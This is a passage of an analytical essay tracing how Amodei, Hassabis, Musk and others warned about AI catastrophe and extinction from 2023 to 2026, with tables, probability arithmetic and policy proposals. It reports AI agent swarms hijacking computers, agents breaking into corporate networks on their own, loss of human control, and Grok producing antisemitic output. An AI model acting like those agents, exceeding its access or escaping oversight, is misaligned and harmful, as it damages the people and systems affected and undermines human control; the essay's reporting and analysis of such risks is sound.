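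Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei attributed this more to the limits of the agents' abilities than to their good behaviour. Those abilities are rising fast, and if alignment doesn't improve as well, a later swarm will behave just as badly and do much more harm. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing.

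This is a catastrophe claim, and a much more precise one than he had made the year before. Amodei specified what would happen, by what means, how soon and roughly at what cost. By the definition in the survey of experts, the botnet would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody. The claim is still hard to test because he wrote that a swarm could be capable of this by some time in 2027, not that one would do it, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen.

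Some readers thought the essay made a stronger claim than it did. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* begins by saying that Amodei "seems to think the product he is building will destroy the world". Two sentences later it lists the dangers he had described as economic disruption, devastating biological or cyber attacks and possibly the loss of human control. Those dangers are grave, but describing them is not predicting the destruction of the world, and none of them amounts to it. NewsBusters treated his podcast remark in much the same way in 2023. Hostile coverage can make it seem that Amodei talks about extinction more than he does.

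Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time.

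Amodei explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when Musk and others called for a six-month pause. He argued that nobody could have used the time well, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment problems to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could do these things, so researchers could learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

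That is a coherent reason for changing his mind, and the change ran in the opposite direction to Altman's. In 2025 Altman told senators that slowing down was not in anyone's interest. A year later Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support within days. Their support only slightly strengthens the case that the warnings continued, because endorsing a rival's essay, like signing the 2023 statement, commits a person to less than making the argument himself.

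### The essay of 30 November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covers the same dangers as Part 1 more briefly and spends more time on what the law should require. Amodei warns of cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model, so here too he claims that AI could cause a catastrophe. He wrote it mainly for American lawmakers.

It also contains his clearest objection to the kind of number he had given at the Axios summit. He writes that when he was deciding whether to work on AI, people sometimes thought of building it as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was wrong because the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it. He says nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

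This sounds like a retreat from 25 percent, but the two statements are compatible. Suppose Amodei thought that the chance of disaster was 2 percent if the world built AI carefully and 40 percent if it didn't, and that the world had a 40 percent chance of being careful. His overall estimate would be

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%.

Amodei could then give VandeHei a figure of 25 percent and tell lawmakers that the risk could be very small, and mean both. The numbers here are invented to illustrate what such a view would imply. Most of the 25 percent would come from his forecast of how people will behave, and only a small part would be danger that remains no matter how careful they are.

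Amodei says the risk can be made very small, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Anthropic's strategy depends on the claim, because competing at the front of the industry to improve its behaviour can work only if good practice can make AI safe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it now, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The complaint is reasonable, and it matters for the record of Amodei's warnings because the second essay describes the same dangers with stronger reassurance.

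Amodei's requests to government were the most demanding he had made. He proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, put the models through tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and would control the pace of progress at the frontier. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the government could halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model.

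Amodei did not want a federal law to override stricter state laws in most areas, or to protect companies from being sued for harm caused by their carelessness. Altman, by contrast, had asked the Senate in 2025 for a single light-touch framework.

Five days before the essay came out, Amodei had also addressed a different existential risk, that humanity could permanently lose its prospects by handing its decisions over to AI, even if the AI harmed nobody. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, had reported on a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside. Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI systems, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). He said that even a promise of safer or more efficient decisions would not justify giving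 up democratic legitimacy, and he mentioned the risk of letting Claude develop its successors without effective human oversight. Because he was defending himself against a report, this is weak evidence of how readily he volunteers such warnings, but it does show that he values human control for its own sake.

### Stronger or more specific

The table compares these statements with what Amodei said in 2023. That July, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI could be "misused on a grand scale", especially in biology, and recommended a testing and auditing regime, according to The American Conservative.

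| Date | Harm he described | How soon | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023 | Misuse on a grand scale; something going wrong on the scale of civilisation | No period in the quoted podcast estimate | Testing and auditing of models |
| September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | No period in the quoted estimate | No chip sales to China; support for displaced workers |
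| January 2026 | AI seizing power, repression by autocracies, biological weapons | Powerful AI perhaps two years away | Chip controls, safety research, transparency laws |
| September 2026 | A swarm of agents taking over the internet, with worse to follow | 6 to 12 months | Outside evaluators and a slower rate of progress |
| November 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | "Everything is happening faster" | Legal speed limits and a government power to halt models |

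Every row is graded as a catastrophe claim, so by that measure his warnings grew neither stronger nor weaker. They became much more specific about the mechanism and, in September 2026, about the date. The remedy also grew stronger, from a testing regime, which adds a step to a company's work, to a power to halt models, which could make a company lose its lead.

For Amodei, this record refutes the broad version of the retreat claim. He made the same kind of warning before and after 2024, and his later audiences included a Washington conference and the lawmakers for whom he wrote the November essay. The record gives much less support to the claim that the leaders kept warning of extinction. Amodei's clearest link to the word "extinction" is still his signature on the 2023 statement. In his later warnings he allows for extinction without asserting it, and people who cite them as extinction claims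 overstate them.

### Catastrophe and competition with China

Another part of the retreat claim is that talk of competition replaced talk of danger. Amodei has combined the two since at least early 2025. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, he gave an interview to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that covered both tighter export controls and how readily R1 provided information about biological weapons. In March he discussed American leadership in AI at the Council on Foreign Relations (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In his interview at the Axios summit, he gave his odds of disaster and also said that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

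He connects them in two ways. First, his list of disasters includes an autocracy with the most powerful AI, which it could use to repress people. Losing the race would therefore be a catastrophe, not just a commercial or military setback. This is why he says in the January essay that democracies should move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

The second connection is that a lead over China buys time for safety. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, American companies spend d months on extra safety work, and export controls set Chinese companies back by e months. The lead that remains is

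L − d + e.

Amodei would like the delay, d, to be a year or two. If the existing lead is shorter than that, American companies can delay that long and stay ahead only if the controls set China back a long way. So in his November essay he backed three bills that would tighten the tracking of exported chips, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. He also wants better protection against the theft of models and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic has argued that talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation are the only reasons Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones.

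Critics have attacked both connections. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. This is a serious problem for Amodei, because an AI system that escapes control is dangerous whichever country built it. His best reply would be that a secure lead gives a country time to be careful that it wouldn't have in a close race.

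The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* questions whether export controls can get a lagging competitor to stop racing. The column draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four parameters are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on their values, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The columnist says Amodei assumes the last case. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees catastrophe as worse than it did before, and a shortage of chips doesn't have that effect.

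Amodei could reply that his plan doesn't require China to want to stop, as long as it can't catch up while American companies are being careful. But a slower Chinese laboratory might still build something dangerous a few years later, so the controls only postpone that risk. Removing it would take an agreement with China, which his third step calls for, and the controls may make that agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described the September essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

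Amodei's view of such an agreement is unclear. According to The New Indian Express, the September essay sets out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. In November he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. A verifiable pause that included China would address only the first reason. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support one. His answer would show whether competition with China is what keeps him from supporting a pause, or whether he thinks the benefits are worth the remaining danger even without a race.

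## Demis Hassabis's warnings without a number

Amodei gave VandeHei a number despite saying he hates the term p(doom), but Hassabis refuses to give one. On 23 July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis replied that he had no figure because one would imply "a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He would say only that the risk is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he called pretty sobering in itself.

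Hassabis gave similar warnings throughout 2025 and 2026, in Paris, San Francisco, Delhi and Dublin. They changed less than Altman's did. But Hassabis gave no number, so it is hard to tell how worried he is or whether his worry has grown.

### What "non-zero" commits him to

A speaker who says only that the risk is "non-zero" is claiming that its probability is above zero, which would be true even at one in a billion. Anyone who isn't completely certain that AI will never destroy civilisation has to agree.

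"Non-negligible" is a stronger claim. A risk is negligible if it is too small to affect what a sensible person does, and that depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives.

Even a 0.01 percent risk of human extinction is non-negligible, since governments go to great trouble to prevent far fewer deaths than the expected number from such a risk. Someone who put the risk at 25 percent and someone who put it at 0.01 percent could therefore both use Hassabis's words. His own estimate could also rise from 1 percent to 30 percent while he kept using the same phrase, so readers can't tell from it whether he has retreated from his warnings.

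He was more definite when he talked to Fridman about policy. He said that with so much uncertainty and such high stakes on both sides, the only rational approach was "cautious optimism". He also thought there probably needed to be ten times more work on defining and addressing the risks, which suggests he did not consider the danger remote.

Hassabis had explained his refusal more fully in an April 2025 interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Perrigo asked him whether AI systems would seek power and escape human control by default, or whether this was only a tail risk. Hassabis said nobody knew. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed on the question, and he took this as a sign that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk". He said keeping control might be easier than the pessimists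 expected, but there was "still significant risk".

This is a good argument against giving a figure such as 17 percent, but a weaker one against giving a range. Amodei gave a range in 2023, and someone less sure could give a wider one, such as 1 to 50 percent. That would still rule out the views that there is no danger and that disaster is nearly certain.

Hassabis also puts numbers on other things that nobody can measure. He told Fridman that AI would probably have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, and he multiplied the two to get a hundred. He could reply that the Industrial Revolution gives him something to compare AI with, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation build AGI. Another reason to withhold a number, though he doesn't give it himself, is that headline writers tend to quote the top of a range, as NewsBusters did with Amodei's.

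### Two risks and no worst case

Hassabis almost always describes the same two dangers. The first is misuse by bad actors, from individuals to rogue states, who could turn a technology built for good ends to harmful ones. Scientists can use the same access to look for cures or for toxins. Hassabis generally favours open science, and Google DeepMind gave other scientists free use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. But he told Fridman he had not heard a clear solution for keeping powerful systems from the wrong people while leaving them open to everyone else.

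The second danger is that AI systems may depart from their goals or escape human control as they become more autonomous. Hassabis told TIME that preventing this would take guardrails that a highly capable, self-improving system could not move, and called it "an extremely difficult challenge". He considers the two dangers equally important, though he expects them on different timescales. They are also linked, because AI might give early warning that someone is preparing a biological or nuclear attack, but only if that AI is reliable.

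Hassabis leaves out how badly things could end. Perrigo asked him to describe the worst-case scenario. Hassabis said that science fiction had covered it a lot, and described the two dangers. Perrigo objected that this wasn't a worst-case scenario and asked again. Hassabis then mentioned people using AI to find toxins, and moved on to the need for international standards. He didn't warn of extinction despite these clear invitations to do so, although he had signed a statement about it less than two years before.

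This exchange supports the retreat claim only if Hassabis used to answer such questions more bluntly, and an earlier interview suggests he didn't. Perrigo had also interviewed him for TIME in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Hassabis said then that he would "advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. That warning was vivid but less specific than what he told Perrigo in 2025.

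Hassabis was more concrete at an Axios summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports that he discussed "catastrophic outcomes" such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems. He said this was "probably almost already happening now", though maybe not yet with very sophisticated AI. This is misuse, the easier of his two dangers to describe, since people have attacked infrastructure before.

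### From international rules to an American watchdog

Hassabis proposes minimum standards that apply across borders to address both dangers. He argued for them in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, telling Axios that a race made it harder to keep AI safe and that rules had to be international because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communique. Hassabis compared the problem to climate change, on which he saw less cooperation than before, and had no specific plan for doing better.

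He held to this view for the next year. He told TIME that international standards and cooperation were what kept him up at night, and told Fridman that China and the United States, at least, might need to agree on some basic standards. In a BBC interview at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, republished by MyJoyOnline, he named misuse and loss of control as the two main threats and asked for "smart regulation". Malay Mail (2026) reports that he wanted research into the threats "to be done urgently", and Mugglehead reports that he again called for international minimum standards. But the American government wouldn't accept global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

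On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body for the most capable AI models, a plan that could start without an international agreement. He set it out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay in his newsletter. He based the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under federal oversight.

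The body would first set benchmarks for which models count as "frontier". Their developers would submit each one for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, whichever country it came from. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped other countries would then build on this work to develop shared standards.

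In Paris he had said that rules must be international, but now he was willing to begin with one country. This is a sensible concession after two summits at which the United States declined to go along. American rules would affect foreign developers who want American customers, though they would do less about models built abroad and released for free.

The plan has other weaknesses. The companies would provide most of the money and at first help write the tests, although Hassabis wants the body eventually to have its own tests that developers can't see in advance. A review before release also comes too late to prevent an accident during development. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already caused security incidents during testing by the time Hassabis spoke in Dublin that October. He suggested there that companies should probably test new models offline first, which would help reduce this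 risk.

### Dates without odds

In 2026 Hassabis said more about when the dangers might arrive. In San Francisco in December 2025 he had put AGI 5 to 10 years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. At Google's developer conference in May 2026 he said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he thought AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner. Four years from May 2026 is 2030, so he had mostly moved to the early end of his earlier range.

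He also began to put dates on particular dangers. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an Axios interview about the July essay, quotes him calling the cyber risks of the day "warning shots". He said that within 18 months, those capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats could be part of open-source models that no government controls. The essay adds that people will need robust safeguards to keep control of AI systems that improve themselves. It gives no odds and doesn't mention extinction.

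On 5 August 2026 Hassabis announced that he was handing over the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reported. His later statements therefore come from a senior figure at the company who no longer runs its AI laboratory.

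Hassabis gave qualified support to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026) reproduces his post on X of 12 September, in which he wrote that the details of the proposal needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", and then pointed to his own standards body. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) observed that Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators and Altman had promised the same for OpenAI, but Hassabis made no such commitment for Google DeepMind. He had just given up running the laboratory and may not have been able to make that promise. He had also raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown two months before Amodei's essay, so his support was more than politeness to a rival.

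He spoke about the dangers again on 14 October, at an AI summit in Dublin. By then, AI agents had broken into corporate networks on their own, and he called these incidents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026). He said the incidents weren't major because the systems weren't yet very powerful, but that they could be in the next year or two if companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems. He wanted developers to learn from how biologists and the nuclear industry protect critical systems, and said the world would eventually need an international standards body.

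In Dublin, Hassabis warned, without giving a probability, of a major security incident in the next couple of years if nobody did enough to prevent it. His warning is more useful than a bare 25 percent to people deciding what to protect and how quickly, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend. His audience may not have left very alarmed, since Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* describes him as optimistic overall, especially about science.

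| Date | Occasion | Danger he described | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Axios interview, Paris summit | A race that makes AI unsafe; misuse | Safety mention |
| April 2025 | TIME interview | Misuse, including toxins; losing control of AI | Catastrophe claim |
| July 2025 | Fridman's podcast | A "non-negligible" chance that civilisation destroys itself | Catastrophe claim |
| December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | Attacks on energy and water systems | Catastrophe claim |
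| February 2026 | BBC interview, Delhi summit | Misuse; losing control of AI | Catastrophe claim |
| July 2026 | Essay and Axios interview | Cyber, biological and nuclear threats; losing control of AI | Catastrophe claim |
| September 2026 | Post on X | None named | Safety mention |
| October 2026 | Dublin summit | Major incidents caused by AI agents | Catastrophe claim |

Two of these grades are debatable. The July 2025 answer comes closest to an extinction claim, but Fridman asked about civilisation rather than humanity. The Dublin warning barely counts as a catastrophe claim, because Hassabis did not say how many people a major incident might harm. It counts because agents that break into networks on their own have escaped human control to some extent.

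The two weakest statements are the earliest one and a short post about someone else's essay, so the table doesn't support the idea that his warnings weakened after 2024.

### What his company said

Google's March 2025 submission to the White House hardly mentioned safety, but a few weeks later its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a 145-page safety paper. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is about preventing "severe harm", which the researchers define as harm consequential enough "to significantly harm humanity". They expect that AGI could pose a risk of such harm. They write that existential risks "that permanently destroy humanity" are clearly severe and that any harm that happens regularly is not. Society, rather than Google DeepMind, is to judge whether the harms in between are severe.

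*Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) reported this as a statement that human-level AI could "permanently destroy humanity". That overstates the passage, which is a claim about catastrophe that leaves open the possibility of extinction. The researchers wrote that AGI might cause severe harm and that destroying humanity would be a severe harm, but it doesn't follow that AGI might destroy humanity. They probably did have extinction in mind, since they chose it as their clearest example, and Legg, a co-author, had signed the 2023 statement. But as Nolan points out, they don't specify how AGI might lead to it.

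A company that profits from AI can reasonably leave society to judge how much harm is too much. But the paper excludes governance questions that need wider public involvement, so it offers society no way to express that judgement. In the meantime, Google DeepMind has to decide for itself which dangers to test for. The standards body that Hassabis proposed the following year would take over part of that decision.

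The paper sorts the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which closely match Hassabis's two dangers. The race he complained about in Paris is a structural risk, the kind that arises when countries or companies have conflicting incentives. Better engineering at one laboratory can't do much to reduce it.

Ibrahim, who also signed the 2023 statement and is now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, spoke about extinction more directly. Her estimate appeared in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) on 6 August, the day after Hassabis announced his new role. "It's not zero," she said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She put this down to being an engineer.

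Her reason for giving no number is much the same as Hassabis's, but Royle presents her answer as about human extinction. It is therefore an extinction claim, but about the weakest possible, because it commits her only to a probability above zero. She also said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Hassabis often talks about dangers that could lead to extinction, but neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in his TIME interview, his answer to Fridman or his July essay.

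## Elon Musk's probability estimates

Unlike Hassabis, Musk readily gives numerical estimates, and in early 2025 he gave them for the probability of human extinction. By the summer of 2026 he was predicting an age of abundance. When an interviewer asked whether his earlier estimate still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

### Two estimates in early 2025

On 28 February 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Musk whether AI might help with hard engineering problems, such as heat shields, and be a net benefit. According to Sportskeeda, Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and added "only 20% chance of annihilation". The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* reports that he also told Rogan he had always thought AI would be an existential risk "and that's turning out to be true".

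Musk's 20 percent, like Amodei's 25 percent, may include bad futures that people survive, although "annihilation" means extinction. Musk described one bad outcome in which an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" executes people for misgendering someone. If his 20 percent included that outcome, his estimate for extinction alone was lower.

He gave a better-defined estimate on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, in an episode that premiered on 17 March. Cruz asked whether Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was real, and then asked, "how real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" The Spectator quotes Musk as answering that this was 20 percent likely, maybe 10, in five to ten years.

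Other versions of the exchange differ. In The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Musk answers "Likely, maybe 10%" and gives the time frame as "Actually 10 years". In Metacast's *Complete Interview-A Sit Down w Elon Musk at the WH*, a machine transcript of the same audio, the time frame is "Fat ten years".

The Spectator's version is very probably right, because "fat ten years" is meaningless and software might transcribe a quickly spoken "five to ten years" that way. Both transcripts also seem to be missing the start of the previous answer, since "Likely, maybe 10%" is an odd reply unless a number came first. Musk then said the glass was 80 to 90 percent full, which leaves 10 to 20 percent empty. That range fits an answer that began with another number, but not 10 percent alone.

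### The risk per year

Because Musk gave Cruz a period, his estimate can be turned into a yearly rate and compared with estimates for other periods. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. Humanity's chance of surviving n years is then (1 − r)ⁿ. If P is the probability of extinction over the whole period, that chance must equal 1 − P, so

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 20 percent probability over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual probability of 1 − 0.8^0.1, or about 2.2 percent. The next table gives the annual probability for each combination of Musk's figures.

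| Total probability | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.4 percent a year | 2.2 percent a year |
| 10 percent | 2.1 percent a year | 1.0 percent a year |

The highest yearly risk implied by Musk's answer to Cruz is more than four times the lowest. However, a 10 percent risk over five years and a 20 percent risk over ten work out to almost the same yearly risk.

Musk probably does not think the risk is constant from year to year. He told Cruz that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in ten years, and that there would ultimately be billions of humanoid robots. Killer robots could hardly annihilate humanity until people had built a great many of them, so his predictions imply that the danger should start low and grow. The yearly rate is an average over the period, so the risk in any particular year could be higher or lower.

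There is also reason to doubt that Musk worked out the figures carefully. Earlier in the same interview, he said he was finding 80 percent waste and 20 percent fraud in government, and a little later he said it was 80 percent incompetence and 20 percent malice. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he said the United States was "1,000%" going to go bankrupt without AI and robots. He seems to use 80 to 20 to mean "mostly one thing, but a fair amount of the other". His 20 percent estimate shows that he took extinction seriously, but he might as easily have said 15 or 25 percent.

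### A White House adviser's answer

Musk was working for the government when he spoke to Cruz. A photo caption in KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It* identifies him as a White House senior adviser on 9 March 2025, eight days before the episode came out. They recorded it at the White House, according to the Verdict with Ted Cruz podcast page *Elon Musk*.

A month after Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", Musk, an adviser to the same administration, told a senator in the White House that robots might kill everyone within ten years. This is some evidence against the claim that AI company leaders retreated from such warnings.

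The conversation was friendly and mostly about government waste. Musk was not testifying, and he didn't ask Cruz to do anything about the danger. Cruz replied that America was in a race with China, and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." Musk went along with the change of subject, and neither man mentioned that robots that annihilate humanity would kill Americans too, whoever built them. Musk said America was likely to win for the next few years, after which the outcome would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips.

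Cruz moved the discussion directly from Musk's extinction claim to competitiveness. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, not a strong source, reports that he later repeated the number on a television talk show. But when he opened the Senate hearing with Altman less than two months after the podcast, his theme was still the race with China.

### July 2025

Musk raised the subject again on 9 July 2025, when he presented Grok 4, his company's new model. According to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity he*, Musk asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" and predicted that it would most likely be good. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the speed of AI progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

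Musk named no catastrophe, so the remark counts only as a safety mention. Still, few chief executives would have said it while selling a product. Whether xAI could control what it built was also a practical question that week, because Grok had attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler" the day before.

Musk gave odds again at an event called X Takeover in the same month as the launch, though later coverage sometimes treats the launch as the point at which he stopped worrying. In the raw transcript on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page, he says the future is "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome", with perhaps a 10 percent chance of a "situation like Terminator". He did not say what period these odds covered. Some people survive in the Terminator films, so the cautious reading is that he meant a catastrophe rather than extinction.

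### Abundance, and a warning in court

From late 2025 Musk talked more and more about how rich AI would make everyone. On a podcast in January 2026 he advised people not to save for retirement because "it won't matter" in 10 or 20 years, according to Fortune. In February he said only AI and robots could solve the American national debt.

Musk warned of extinction again on 28 April 2026, while testifying in a federal court in Oakland, California. He had sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026), and gave *Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one. He also testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

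Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reports. When Musk kept returning to threats to all humanity, she told him "It's enough" and said the jury had got the point, according to SFist (2026).

Musk made this extinction claim under oath but gave no odds. He had something to gain from it, because the more dangerous AI seemed, the worse it would look for OpenAI to have put profit first. But he had told Rogan much the same outside court a year earlier, so the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation. One OpenAI employee gave a less flattering account of Musk's concern, testifying that Musk had called him a "jackass" when challenged over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal.

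### Whether he still believes the 20 percent

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk in July 2026. *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) begins with his prediction of "amazing abundance" within ten years, barring something like a world war. Minton Beddoes reminded him of the 10 to 20 percent estimate he had given Cruz, said he now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view.

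Musk said, "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots. It's not zero." He said he had decided to look on the bright side because he saw no way to stop AI's momentum. When asked again whether the chance was still 10 to 20 percent, he replied that in the long run we are all dead, and that life was all about the journey because the universe would end as a thin grey soup.

Minton Beddoes pointed out that ten years was rather sooner than that. She asked whether Musk would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said. It isn't clear whether he meant that he would board the rocket or only that he saw her point. Either way, he had moved from how likely the disaster is to whether anyone can prevent it. People who can't prevent a disaster may sensibly stop thinking about the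 odds, but that doesn't reduce the risk.

Musk also predicts in the interview that humans probably won't be in charge in ten years, for the same reason that chimpanzees aren't in charge now. Amodei and Hassabis treat such a loss of control as a catastrophe to prevent, while Musk considers it more or less settled. He hopes that giving AI good values, above all a love of truth and curiosity, will make it want people to prosper. If he is wrong about those values, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

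His attitude to slowing down also changed. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Katie Miller that he would slow AI and robotics if he could, but that he couldn't (transcript in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity*, 2025). By July he said he sometimes thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies are building both the AI and the robots.

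Musk was still worried, however. He told Minton Beddoes that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a single day. He wanted the leading companies, including Chinese ones, to hold a call about safety every week or two, and to test one another's new models for a week or two before release. Under his proposal, governments would step in if a company ignored a serious danger. He had suggested the calls to Hassabis before Hassabis published his own plan that month. These measures are modest given Musk's recent talk of annihilation, but they make sense only if he thinks people can still reduce the risk.

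| Date | Occasion | What he said | Event | Period | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Rogan's podcast | 20 percent | Annihilation | None quoted | Extinction claim |
| 17 March 2025 | Cruz's podcast | 20 percent, maybe 10 | Killer robots annihilating humanity | Five to ten years | Extinction claim |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 launch | "Most likely" good | AI being bad for humanity | None | Safety mention |
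| July 2025 | X Takeover | About 10 percent | A "situation like Terminator" | None | Catastrophe claim |
| 28 April 2026 | Court in Oakland | "Could kill us all" | Everyone's death | None quoted | Extinction claim |
| July 2026 | The Economist | "Not zero" | Killer robots wiping out humanity, in the question | None | Extinction claim, barely |
| September 2026 | Post about Amodei's essay | "Dario is right" | None named | None | Safety mention |

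Musk's estimates stayed the same until the middle of 2025. In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that the chance of AI "goes bad" was perhaps 10 to 20 percent, and "not zero". In early 2025 he gave the same range for annihilation, a much worse outcome, so his warnings had if anything become stronger. In July 2026 he repeated "not zero" but left out the range. Ibrahim gave the same answer two weeks later, but she had not given a figure before.

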